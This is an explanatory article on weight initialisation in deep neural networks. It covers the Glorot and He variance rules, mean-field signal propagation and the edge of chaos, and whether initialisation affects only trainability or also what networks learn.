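# Weight initialisation for signal propagation: does it make deep networks trainable, or does it also decide what they learn?

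## What is initialisation for, and what are the two accounts of why it helps?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, most of them called weights. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Weight initialisation sets the weights' values before training begins. A program almost always draws them at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) or uniform distribution, and "initialisation" refers to both the draw and the rule that fixes the distribution. The most important choice is how widely the distribution spreads, which is called the initialisation scale and written σ_w. If the scale is badly chosen, a deep network may learn nothing. It is harder to say whether a good scale does more than prevent this, and in particular whether it influences what the trained network computes.

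### The parts of a network and how training changes them

The plainest kind of deep network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers x and puts out another list h, in two steps:

z = Wx + b, then h = φ(z).

W is the layer's weight matrix, with one weight for each pair of an incoming and an outgoing number. The entries of b are the biases, constants that shift the result and usually start at zero. They are unrelated to inductive bias, which comes up below. The entries of z are the pre-activations. The activation function φ acts on each of them separately and makes the layer nonlinear; without it, the whole stack would amount to one matrix multiplication. Two common activation functions in this field are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones unchanged, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps every number to between −1 and 1. Each entry of h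 is the output of one unit, or neuron. The number of units in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Its gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each weight or bias were changed slightly on its own. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the last layer back to the first. To lower the loss, gradient descent then subtracts from each weight its gradient times a constant called the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Adam, a popular alternative, also divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with tiny gradients still move at a useful pace. Many recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small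 fraction at each step. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, which means a measure meant to improve performance on new data.

Training accuracy is the share of training examples that a network classifies correctly, and test accuracy is the same share on examples kept out of training. A network interpolates its training labels when it fits them almost perfectly. Large networks do this easily, so two can both reach 100% training accuracy and still differ greatly in test accuracy.

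### Why the weights cannot all start equal

If every weight in the network starts at the same value, two units in the same layer receive the same inputs, compute the same output and get the same gradient, so their weights change by the same amount. The units remain identical however long training runs, and a layer of 256 units can compute no more than a layer with one unit. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, tests this on a layer of 16 units. The gradients of any two units differed by 0.00 with constant weights, while the largest difference with random weights was between 0.09 and 0.21, depending on the software library.

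Random weights remove the problem, and this is called symmetry breaking. *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, calls it perhaps the only requirement on initial weights "known with complete certainty". Very little randomness can be enough. In *Beyond Signal Propagation*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) built an image classifier with almost all its weights at zero, so that every unit in a layer began as a copy of the others. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output unchanged, carried the signal through. The network still reached high accuracy on standard benchmarks, because operations on graphics processors are not perfectly repeatable and the tiny discrepancies were enough to separate the copies. In their smaller experiment on handwritten digits, duplicating units at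 the start lowered test accuracy, and adding a little independent noise to each copy largely restored it.

So the units have to differ somehow, but weights of almost any size allow that. The network's depth constrains how large the weights should be.

### Why their size matters

A signal crossing a deep network passes through one matrix after another, and their effects multiply. If each of 50 layers scales the signal by 0.9, only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 of it is left at the end. If each layer scales it by 1.1 instead, the signal grows by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117. This small difference in scaling per layer changes the final signal by a factor of more than 20,000.

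A real layer stretches some directions more than others, so no single number describes it fully, but the typical factor by which it scales a signal rises with the size of the weights and the width of the layer. Gradients can also shrink or grow as they pass backward through the network, because backpropagation multiplies them by the transposes of the same matrices and by the slopes of the activation function. When the product shrinks, the early layers receive almost no gradient and their weights barely change. When it grows, one step can change the weights so much that the next computation overflows.

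*Numerical Stability and Initialization* calculates how gradients scale in ReLU networks of width 256. With initial weights of standard deviation 0.01, each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by 0.0128, so about 10⁻¹⁷ of it is left after nine layers. With standard deviation 1, the factor is 128, and nine layers increase the mean square by about 10¹⁹. The paper also reports training results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. A network with ten hidden layers and the smaller initial weights had 10% accuracy after ten passes through the data, the same as guessing. A network with one hidden layer reached 87% with initial weights of the same size. The ten-layer network reached 85% to 87% when its initial weights were scaled to keep the per-layer factor near 1.

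### Two accounts of what a good start does

One reading of these results, the trainability account, is that initialisation only makes training possible. It gives the weights a scale at which signals and gradients can pass through the layers without vanishing or exploding. The data and the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) then determine what the network learns, and nothing of the starting point remains in the finished network. *Numerical Stability and Initialization* leans towards this account: "A good initialization gets training started." The chapter points out that the variance calculation describes the network only before its first step. Once SGD has moved the weights, nothing in the initialisation holds the per-layer factor near 1, and deep networks rely on other mechanisms to keep their signals in range.

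The other account starts from the fact that data never determine what a learner should predict on examples it has not seen. Tom Mitchell, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), used "bias" for "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples, and argued that every learner needs one. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) says a learner has a soft inductive bias when it can represent many solutions but favours some over others that fit equally well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that much of this preference is implicit in deep learning, since nobody designed the algorithm to have it. On the bias account, part of the preference comes from the initial weights and survives training.

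Initialisation could influence what a network learns in two ways. First, a random draw of weights produces some functions far more often than others, which gives the network a prior over functions before training. Second, gradient descent takes small steps and tends to stop once the network fits the data, so the solution it finds is often close to where it began. *Optimization for Training Deep Models* compares starting at a point θ₀ to holding a prior belief, centred on θ₀, about where the final weights lie. If θ₀ is near zero, units stay largely independent unless the data strongly favour linking them. If θ₀ is large, the random draw determines which units interact at the start and how, and training may take a long time to correct interactions that don't suit the data. The chapter also warns that a starting point can help optimisation but harm generalisation.

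The argument is older than today's initialisation rules. Around 2006, researchers got deep networks to work by first training each layer on unlabelled data, then using the resulting weights as the start of ordinary training. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) asked whether this pre-training helped because it made the loss easier to minimise or because it acted as a regulariser. They noted that the two explanations were "not necessarily mutually exclusive".

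They first tested a simpler explanation, that pre-trained weights helped only because they were a better size. They drew new weights independently from the distribution of pre-trained weights in each layer, which kept the sizes but destroyed the structure. For a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits, test error was 1.77% from an ordinary random start, 1.69% from the resampled weights and 1.37% from the real pre-trained ones, so size explained little of the gain. They then compared 400 runs with pre-training and 400 without. At the same training loss, the pre-trained networks had lower test loss, which points to a bias. This result does not carry over directly to the choice of σ_w, because pre-trained weights contain information about the data and a random draw does not. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) state the same contrast explicitly for randomly drawn weights in *Do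 Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*.

### How to tell the accounts apart

The comparison by Erhan and colleagues contains the test needed to separate the two accounts. The test is to train the same network from two initialisations and first check whether each run fits the training data. If only one run fits, the initialisations differ in trainability. If both fit but predict differently on new data, the initialisations differ in bias. Two random draws give somewhat different networks even under the same rule, so the comparison has to average over many draws.

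The 2015 paper by Kaiming He and colleagues that introduced a now-standard initialisation for ReLU contains a clear example of initialisation affecting trainability. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), the same network converged under one Gaussian initialisation but not under another that differed in a single parameter.

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, found a case in which the starting weights affected how well a network generalised but not whether it could be trained. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on the ten-category photograph set CIFAR-10, once from an ordinary random start and once from weights first trained to fit randomly assigned labels. Under plain SGD, both runs reached 100% training accuracy at about the same speed, but test accuracy was 84.8%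 from the random start and 56.0% from the other. In the second run, SGD changed the bad solution only enough to fit the correct labels, moving the weights a relative distance of about 0.2, compared with 0.95 from the random start.

The gap disappeared, with both starts reaching 95.3% accuracy, when Liu and colleagues added random crops and flips of the images, a penalty on squared weights, and momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next). They had made the bad start by deliberately training the network on nonsense, and no ordinary random draw would produce it. The experiment therefore shows that a starting point can decide between solutions that fit equally well, but leaves open whether the scale of a random draw ever does so.

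Two confounds can spoil the test, and the first is a learning rate tuned for only one of the initialisations. Changing the scale of the weights changes the size of the gradients, so a rate that suits one initialisation may be far too large or too small for another. Comparisons of optimisers show how much this can distort results. In *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* (2026), the best learning rates of different optimisers differed by a median of 1.5 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the problem, and in nearly all of the 19 settings the ranking changed once each method had its own tuned rate. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports similar reversals in language-model training. There is no reason to expect comparisons of initialisations to be less sensitive. Tuning the rate separately for each initialisation would help, but the learning rate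 can itself affect which solution training finds. Liu and colleagues kept to standard schedules for this reason, since a few steps at an enormous rate might have moved SGD away from the bad initialisation. A convincing comparison therefore needs to test each initialisation at a range of learning rates.

The other confound is stopping training too early, which can make a slow start look like a permanent handicap. This misled Bengio and colleagues, who found lower training error in pre-trained networks in 2007 and concluded that pre-training helps optimisation. They had used early stopping, which halts training when performance on held-out data stops improving. When Erhan and colleagues ran the comparison without early stopping, pre-trained networks had higher training error but still had lower test error.

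Both problems appear in the clothing experiment from *Dive into Deep Learning*. Besides two extreme scales, *Numerical Stability and Initialization* tried a third that halves the mean squared signal at every ReLU layer. That network trained, and finished between zero and five percentage points behind the best one, depending on the software library. All the runs used the same learning rate and stopped after ten passes through the data, so the gap could come from a lasting bias toward worse functions or from unfinished training.

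The two accounts are compatible. An initial scale that is far too small or too large can stop a very deep network from training, and smaller differences within the trainable range might still affect which solution the network reaches. How much of this effect lasts may depend on the rest of the training recipe. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a 29-point gap under plain SGD shrank to four points when they added only random crops and flips.

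## How do the Glorot and He rules choose the size of the weights?

The Glorot and He rules set the variance of a layer's initial weights from the layer's width. Both come from calculating the factor by which one layer multiplies the variance of a signal, then solving for the weight variance that makes this factor 1. They differ in how they treat the activation function, which amounts to a factor of 2 at every layer of a ReLU network. Programmers also call them Xavier and Kaiming initialisation, after Xavier Glorot and Kaiming He.

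Here Var(W) is the variance of a single weight. Much of the later theory uses the notation σ_w²/n for the same quantity, where n is the number of inputs to a unit, so that σ_w does not depend on the width.

### The forward rule

A unit's fan-in, written n_in, is the number of inputs it receives. Its bias starts at zero, so its pre-activation is just a weighted sum of those inputs:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

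Suppose the weights are independent of each other and of the inputs, with mean zero and variance Var(W). Then z also has mean zero, and its variance is the average of z². Squaring the sum gives n_in squared terms, such as w₁²x₁², and many cross terms, such as w₁w₂x₁x₂. The cross terms average to zero because the weights are independent and have mean zero. Each squared term averages Var(W) × E[x²], where E[x²] is the mean squared input. Adding them up gives

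Var(z) = n_in × Var(W) × E[x²].

The inputs are the previous layer's activations. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line of slope 1, so for small signals E[x²] is close to the variance of the previous layer's pre-activations. Each layer then multiplies the variance by n_in × Var(W), and setting this factor to 1 gives Var(W) = 1/n_in.

This fan-in rule is older than Glorot's. Luther and Seung (2019), in *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks*, trace it to a 1998 chapter by Yann LeCun and colleagues, and it is often called LeCun initialisation. A textbook example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows why the formula has to include the width. It passes random data through 20 tanh layers whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 regardless of width. At width 16, the variance factor per layer is 16 × 0.05² = 0.04, which would leave about 10⁻²⁸ of the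 variance after 20 layers. The same standard deviation would be right for a width of 400, where the factor is 1.

### The backward rule and Glorot's compromise

Gradients pass through the same weights in the opposite direction. Each activation feeds n_out units in the next layer, a number called its fan-out. By the chain rule, the gradient at that activation is a weighted sum of the gradients at those units. The layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by n_out × Var(W), by the same argument as before and again assuming that the activation function has slope 1. This factor equals 1 when Var(W) = 1/n_out.

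A layer can meet both conditions only if n_in = n_out. For other layers, Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, proposed a compromise:

Var(W) = 2/(n_in + n_out).

The Glorot rule sets the variance of the weights to 1 divided by the average of the layer's input and output widths. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 250 outputs, this gives 0.0016, so the signal's variance is multiplied by 1.6 going forward and the gradient's by 0.4 going backward. When the widths are equal, the formula reduces to LeCun's 1/n, where n is the number of inputs. Partly for this reason, the name "Xavier" is used for both rules. *Introduction to Computer Vision* uses it for LeCun's rule, while the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses it for the averaged formula.

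Glorot and Bengio stated their rule for a uniform distribution. Numbers spread evenly between −a and a have variance a²/3, so the required range is

a = √6 / √(n_in + n_out).

The common practice at the time was to draw weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the fan-in. These weights have a variance of 1/(3n), a third of the 1/n that the fan-in rule requires. In the linear approximation, each layer therefore keeps a third of the signal's variance, and five layers keep about 0.4%.

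The compromise gets harder when units in the same layer have different fan-ins, as they can in a sparse network, where most connections are missing. *Heterogeneous Connectivity in Sparse Networks* (2026) points out that keeping activations steady then requires a different weight variance at each unit, while keeping gradients steady requires one variance across the layer. The paper uses a single variance based on the mean fan-in, which gave stable training in all its tests.

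### The 2010 experiments

Glorot and Bengio trained image classifiers with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Because the hidden layers all had the same width n, the main experiment compared n × Var(W) = 1 with n × Var(W) = 1/3 and did not test the compromise between fan-in and fan-out. They also reported the same gains in networks whose layers widened or narrowed with depth.

Much of the paper is about saturation. An S-shaped activation function is nearly flat at both ends, so a unit pushed to either end passes back almost no gradient. The sigmoid, which maps every number to between 0 and 1, had the worst problem. In a network with four hidden layers, the outputs of the last hidden layer fell to almost 0 early in training and stayed there until around the hundredth epoch. With five hidden layers, they never recovered. Glorot and Bengio suggested that the random features reaching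 the output layer are useless at first, so training pushes them towards zero. The sigmoid is nearly flat where its output is close to zero, whereas tanh is steepest there and passes gradients easily. Under the old initialisation, tanh units still saturated one layer after another, starting from the input, and Glorot and Bengio could not explain why.

At the start of training, they also measured how much a tanh layer stretched small changes in its input. The average factor was about 0.8 under the new rule and 0.5 under the old one. (Even the new figure is below 1 because the rule fixes the average of the squared factor, which is always at least as large as the square of the average.)

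Their analysis also shows that, in a network with layers of equal width, weights that are too small slow every layer equally at first, the early layers no more than the others. The gradient of a weight is the activation entering it times the gradient at the unit it feeds. Small weights shrink activations as they pass forward through the network and gradients as they pass backward. The two effects balance, so the weight gradients have the same variance in every layer, proportional to (n × Var(W))^d in a network of depth d. During training, the weight gradients came to differ between layers, especially under the old initialisation.

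The test errors below are percentages for networks with five hidden layers. Softsign is an S-shaped function that flattens more gradually than tanh. Shapeset-3×2 contains computer-generated pictures of one or two simple shapes, and Small-ImageNet contains small greyscale photographs in ten categories.

| Activation and initialisation | Shapeset-3×2 | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | Small-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
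| Tanh, old | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.90 | 70.58 |
| Tanh, new | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 | 68.57 |
| Softsign, old | 16.27 | 1.64 | 55.78 | 69.14 |
| Softsign, new | 16.06 | 1.72 | 53.80 | 68.13 |
| Sigmoid, old | 82.61 | 2.21 | 57.28 | 70.66 |

The new rule cut the tanh network's error on Shapeset by more than 11 points. A program generated fresh Shapeset images throughout training, so the network had no fixed set of examples to memorise. The gap must therefore come mostly from a difference in trainability, meaning how well training reduced the loss. A poorly chosen learning rate probably didn't cause it, since Glorot and Bengio tuned the rate separately for each model. They also tried giving each weight its own learning rate, based on estimates of the loss's curvature. This reduced the tanh network's error with the old initialisation, but the error was still higher than with the new one.

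The other three datasets are finite, and on them the tanh network's test error fell by between 0.1 and 3 points. The paper gives only test errors for these datasets, so the gains could come from a better fit to the training data or from reaching solutions that generalise better.

### Where He's factor of 2 comes from

The argument so far treats the activation function as a straight line through zero, which is wrong for ReLU. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, redid the calculation. If the weights are symmetric around zero and the biases are zero, a pre-activation z is as likely to be negative as positive. ReLU keeps only the positive half, so the mean squared activation is half the variance of z:

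E[x²] = ½ Var(z).

With this substitution in the forward formula, each layer multiplies the variance by ½ × n_in × Var(W). He's rule sets Var(W) = 2/n_in, which makes this factor 1. The calculation must use the mean square of the activations rather than their variance, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so do not average to zero.

The backward calculation has the same ½ for a different reason. The slope of ReLU is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so on average half of the squared gradient passes through. This gives Var(W) = 2/n_out.

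Either condition is enough on its own, so He and colleagues did not average the two. If the weights follow the fan-out version, each layer multiplies the forward variance by n_in/n_out. One layer's output width is the next layer's input width, so the intermediate widths cancel when these ratios are multiplied, leaving only the ratio of the first width to the last. In a network that widens from 64 to 512, the forward variance falls by a factor of 8 over the whole depth, which is harmless because it does not compound with each added layer. PyTorch offers both versions and uses fan-in by default.

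In a ReLU network with 50 layers of equal width n, Glorot's rule sets the variance of the weights to 1/n. Each layer then halves the variance of the signal, so after 50 layers only 2⁻⁵⁰ of it is left, or about 10⁻¹⁵. The variance of the gradients shrinks by the same factor in the backward pass. He's rule sets the variance of the weights to 2/n, which keeps the variance of the signal constant through all 50 layers. Neither result depends on n.

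Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, proved the forward result for any fixed input. Averaged over random draws of the weights, the mean squared activation stays constant when Var(W) = 2/n_in, grows exponentially with depth when the variance is larger, and decays exponentially when it is smaller. Small departures from this variance therefore matter in deep networks. The Keras library at that time cut off its version of He's Gaussian at two standard deviations, which removes about 23% of the variance. Over 50 layers, this shrinks the mean squared activation to about 0.77⁵⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶ of its initial value. Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks of various depths on MNIST and counted the epochs needed to reach 20% test accuracy. A well-initialised network of depth 100 reached it sooner than one of depth 10, though such a low threshold measures only how soon learning begins.

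He's rule preserves the signal's size only on average, and individual draws fluctuate around that mean. Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026) proved in *Optimal Initialization in Depth* that the typical signal still shrinks under He's rule in deep, narrow networks with a leaky version of ReLU.

### The 2015 experiments

He and colleagues wanted to train deep image classifiers from scratch on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. At the time, many networks started from Gaussian weights with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, and those with more than about eight convolutional layers (layers that apply small filters across an image) were hard to train. He's formula shows that these weights were too small. In one network with ten such layers, it gives standard deviations between 0.021 and 0.059. Using 0.01 throughout instead makes the gradient at the second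 layer about 17,000 times smaller.

They then compared their rule with a Gaussian of variance 1/n, which they called Xavier initialisation. A 22-layer ReLU network converged under both, although its error began to fall earlier under He's rule. A 30-layer network converged only under He's rule. With Xavier weights, its gradients vanished and it learned nothing, even with more epochs. Under Xavier initialisation, the standard deviation of the signal shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer, or about 2,000 over 22 layers and 33,000 over 30. This shrinkage grows smoothly with depth, and the derivation doesn't give a depth at which training fails, so the difference between 22 and 30 layers had to be found by experiment.

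He and colleagues compared final accuracy on a 14-layer network that trained with either rule. The top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's best guess was wrong, was 33.90% with Glorot's rule and 33.82% with He's. The top-5 error, the share for which the correct label was not among the network's five best guesses, was 13.44% with Glorot's rule and 13.34% with He's. He and colleagues saw no "clear superiority of one to the other on accuracy".

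He's rule made the 30-layer network trainable, but its errors, 38.56% and 16.59%, were clearly worse than those of the 14-layer network. He and colleagues suggested that they might have added depth in the wrong way, or that the task was too simple to need it.

These results favour the trainability account. Doubling the weight variance determined whether a 30-layer network could learn, but made almost no difference to test error at 14 layers. The results don't rule out a bias in what networks learn, since a factor of 2 is a small change in scale and the comparison covers one architecture. Regularisation could also have hidden such a bias. For their large models, He and colleagues used random crops and flips, weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Similar measures erased the influence of a far worse starting point in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

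Later comparisons also mostly show faster training. A post on soumith.ch (2014) describes retraining AlexNet, a 2012 ImageNet classifier, with LeCun's rule. The retrained network reached the original error within 50 epochs, sooner than the published version did. Han (2025), in *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the Xavier and He rules over ten runs of a small ReLU network on a wine dataset. The He rule reduced training loss faster and ended with equal or slightly better validation accuracy.

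Shallow networks don't need such a precise scale. Han also trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST at 25 initial standard deviations and found that training went smoothly anywhere between 0.01 and 0.1. He's rule would give about 0.05 for the first layer of that network but 0.18 to 0.25 for the others, well outside this range. All these runs used Adam with one learning rate, so the best range might be different at another rate. Normalisation layers, which rescale activations as the network runs, make the choice less important still. In *Heterogeneous Connectivity in Sparse Networks*, networks with these layers trained similarly whether the variance was 1/n or 2/n.

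The rules also do not always work best with the activation functions they were derived for. *Beyond Gaussian Initializations* (2025) reports that 20-layer tanh networks tested on MNIST had a validation accuracy, averaged over five epochs, of 94.98% with Glorot weights and 96.32% with He weights. A likely reason is that tanh always brings a number closer to zero, so a rule that treats it as a straight line makes the weights slightly too small. With erf, another S-shaped function, Glorot weights were ahead by 0.09 percentage points.

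### Which variance stays constant?

The derivations average over random weights, but training starts from a single draw. Luther and Seung asked what He's rule holds constant in one fixed network. They split the total variance of a pre-activation, taken over both weights and inputs, into two parts:

total variance = sample variance + squared sample mean.

For a fixed network, the sample mean is the pre-activation's average over inputs, and the sample variance measures how much the pre-activation varies across inputs. Both terms on the right are averages over many networks. He's rule keeps their sum constant, but only the sample variance carries information about which input the network received.

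In a wide ReLU network, the sample variance decays with depth while the squared mean grows to replace it. Multiplying by a random matrix leaves the ratio between them unchanged on average, but ReLU raises each unit's mean and reduces its variance. For inputs with independent, standardised entries, the sample variance falls to about 68% of the sum of the two after the first ReLU layer, and the decay slows with depth. Eventually every input produces almost the same pre-activations, and most units are on for nearly all inputs or off for nearly all of them.

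Luther and Seung tried holding the sample variance constant instead. They ran some data through the network before training, set each bias to cancel that unit's average, and rescaled the weights. This kept inputs distinct, but in a wide ReLU network it multiplied the mean squared gradient by about 1.47 with each layer backward. Keeping gradients steady conflicted with keeping the differences between inputs steady, and Luther and Seung link this conflict to the ordered and chaotic phases of signal-propagation theory.

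To find out which mattered more in practice, they trained two convolutional networks, one to classify CIFAR-10 images and one to outline neurons in microscope pictures. They compared setting both biases and weights in this way with rescaling only the weights to keep the total variance constant. For each method, they tried four learning rates with SGD and four with Adam, using three random seeds per setting. The first method, which holds the sample variance constant, gave faster training in every case. The ratio of mean to variation became similar under both methods within a few thousand steps, but the networks that started with centred units still had lower training loss well past 10,000 steps.

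## Why does a signal survive many layers only at certain settings?

The Glorot and He rules keep the size of a signal steady, but a deep network also has to keep different inputs apart. If every image produces nearly the same activations by layer 50, the output cannot depend on the image, even if those activations are a sensible size. Researchers use mean-field theory to calculate how signal size and the differences between inputs change from layer to layer in a very wide random network, and to predict from this how deep a network can be and still train. The name comes from physics, where a mean-field theory replaces the many separate forces on a particle with their average.

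### Two numbers describe a very wide network

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied networks with random weights and biases. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance σ_w²/n, where n is the fan-in, and the biases have variance σ_b². Each pre-activation is a sum of many small independent terms, so in a very wide layer the pre-activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. For a single input, their variance q is therefore enough to describe the whole layer. For two inputs, the theory also needs c, the correlation between the patterns they produce across the layer's units, which is 1 when the patterns are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

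The weights are random, but their effects average out over so many units that q and c change in a predictable way. The variance follows the length map:

q_new = σ_w² × E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b²

Here z is a Gaussian random variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and E is the average over z. The formula is the fan-in calculation, except that it uses the actual activation function and adds the variance of the biases.

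If the map returns some value q* unchanged, q* is a fixed point. When σ_w is below 1, a tanh network without biases has only the fixed point q* = 0, so every signal shrinks towards zero. When σ_w is above 1, small signals grow, large ones shrink because tanh flattens them, and q settles at a positive value. Random biases make q* positive for any σ_w, because they add variance at every layer. In Poole and colleagues' tanh networks, q often settled within about four layers.

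Once q has settled, the correlation follows a map of its own:

c_new = (σ_w² × E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*

Here u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian numbers with variance q* and correlation c. The value c = 1 is always a fixed point, since identical inputs stay identical. What happens to two slightly different inputs depends on the slope of the map at c = 1, which is

χ₁ = σ_w² × E[φ′(√q* z)²],

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. When c is close to 1, each layer multiplies the gap 1 − c by about χ₁.

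We can also derive χ₁ directly. If a small change in the input shifts each pre-activation in one layer by a small amount, each activation shifts by that amount times φ′, and each pre-activation in the next layer shifts by a weighted sum of these changes. The cross terms in the square of this sum average to zero, as before. The mean squared shift is therefore multiplied by σ_w² times the average of φ′², which is χ₁.

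### Order, chaos and the boundary between them

In the ordered phase, where χ₁ is below 1, small differences between inputs shrink at every layer and their correlation c approaches 1. In the chaotic phase, where χ₁ is above 1, nearly identical inputs move apart until their correlation reaches a fixed point c* below 1, which is the same for every such pair. In both phases, the deep layers lose the information about how similar two inputs originally were. The boundary between the phases, where χ₁ = 1, is the edge of chaos.

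For tanh without biases, the edge is at σ_w = 1, which is LeCun's rule. There q* is 0 and the slope of tanh at 0 is 1, so χ₁ = σ_w² = 1. Biases move the edge to a larger σ_w because they add the same amount to a unit's pre-activation for every input, which makes inputs more alike, and because they push units towards the flat ends of tanh. With σ_b² = 0.05, solving the equations for q* and χ₁ puts the edge at σ_w² ≈ 1.76.

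Poole and colleagues sent a circle of inputs through random tanh networks. The circle contracted towards a point in the ordered phase, but in the chaotic phase it became a tangled curve whose total curvature grew exponentially with depth. They also proved that no shallow network can efficiently reproduce the functions these chaotic networks compute, which they saw as a reason deep networks can represent so much. But the same stretching makes gradients explode, so a network that can represent complicated functions isn't necessarily trainable.

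Hanin (2018) points out in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* that He's rule is the ReLU case of χ₁ = 1. For ReLU, the average of φ′² is ½ for every q, as in He's backward calculation, so χ₁ = σ_w²/2, which equals 1 when σ_w² = 2. With σ_w² = 2 and no biases, every q is a fixed point.

If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying all its weights by a positive constant only rescales the activations, so changing σ_w does not affect the correlation between two inputs.

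Correlations in a ReLU network still drift towards 1 under He's rule. ReLU outputs are never negative, so two unrelated inputs already have a correlation of 1/π ≈ 0.32 after one layer. Luther and Seung described the same effect as a fall in the sample variance to 68% of the total. At the edge of chaos the drift is slow because the slope of the correlation map at c = 1 is exactly 1, so the gap between the correlation and 1 shrinks as a power of depth instead of exponentially.

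### How far information travels

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned these maps into a prediction about trainable depth. Away from the edge of chaos, the distance between c and its fixed point shrinks in proportion to e^(−l/ξ), where l is the number of layers. The depth scale ξ is the number of layers over which the distance falls to about 37% of its value:

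ξ = −1/log χ

The depth scale is ξ = −1/ln χ, where χ is χ₁ in the ordered phase and the slope of the correlation map at c* in the chaotic phase. It is about 9.5 layers when χ is 0.9 and about 100 layers when χ is 0.99. At the edge of chaos, ξ is infinite. The variance q has its own depth scale, but for tanh this stays short even at the edge, so the signal soon loses information about the input's size.

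In a network of constant width, the mean squared gradient is also multiplied by χ₁ at each layer of the backward pass. Over 100 layers, χ₁ = 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original size, and χ₁ = 1.1 enlarges it by a factor of about 14,000.

The derivation for gradients assumes the backward-pass weights are independent of the forward-pass weights, although they are the same weights. To test the approximation, Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients in random networks with 240 layers of 300 units, using MNIST digits as input. The gradients grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates. Predictions were less accurate near the edge of chaos, mainly because the networks were not infinitely wide.

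Schoenholz and colleagues then trained tanh networks with between 10 and 300 layers, setting σ_b² to 0.05 and varying σ_w² from 1 to 4. Training succeeded when the depth was below about 6ξ. At that depth, only e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, of the initial distance from the fixed correlation is left. The limit was similar on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they had no explanation for the factor of 6.

This limit makes the right initialisation scale much more important in deep networks. In the ordered phase, a 20-layer network needs a depth scale of at least 3.3 layers, so χ₁ must be above about 0.74. A 300-layer network needs a depth scale of at least 50 layers, so χ₁ must be above 0.98.

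Stopping training too early probably doesn't explain the depth limit on MNIST, which looked much the same after 200 training steps as after 14,000. The learning rate is harder to rule out. Schoenholz and colleagues searched over a wide range of rates, but then used a single rate at every σ_w for each optimiser and range of depths. Some of the chaotic networks, whose gradients are large, might have trained at a lower rate.

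Dropout makes it possible to test whether the similarity of inputs matters separately from the size of gradients. Each pass switches off different units, so even two copies of the same input produce different activations. The value c = 1 is then no longer a fixed point, and ξ is finite at every σ_w. Gradients can still keep a steady size, because for a single input dropout only acts like a slight increase in σ_w. Yet dropping just 1% of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and ξ predicted which networks would train. If steady gradients were enough, very deep networks with dropout would still have trained near the old edge of chaos, so a network apparently also needs to preserve the relations between inputs.

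### The edge of chaos is a line, and one point on it is special

Many pairs of σ_w and σ_b satisfy χ₁ = 1. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, asked which of these pairs let a network keep information about its inputs at unlimited depth. With random biases (σ_b > 0), the correlation between any two inputs still goes to 1 with depth, however slowly. The final correlation depends on the initial one only at the pair where σ_b = 0. For tanh, this pair is LeCun's rule with zero biases.

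With tanh, σ_w = 1 and no biases, the signal survives many layers because it fades slowly. When the mean squared pre-activation q is small, each layer changes it to approximately q − 2q². It therefore falls roughly as 1/(2l), where l is the number of layers, and is about 0.005 after 100 layers. Small pre-activations stay where tanh is nearly a straight line. A linear layer of unlimited width doesn't change correlations, so each further layer distorts them less as the pre-activations shrink. With a smaller σ_w and no biases, correlations would also survive in theory, but the signal shrinks exponentially. In Combette and colleagues' simulations with a sine activation function, it became too small for the computer's arithmetic after a few dozen layers.

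The result holds for bounded activation functions with no curvature at zero, such as tanh and sine. When Combette and colleagues gave the sine curvature at zero by adding a squared term, all the correlations collapsed with depth, even at the critical setting.

### Why the average can hold while the typical signal shrinks

These results all assume that the width goes to infinity before the depth does. In a network of finite width, each layer's effect on the signal is partly random, and these random factors multiply together across layers.

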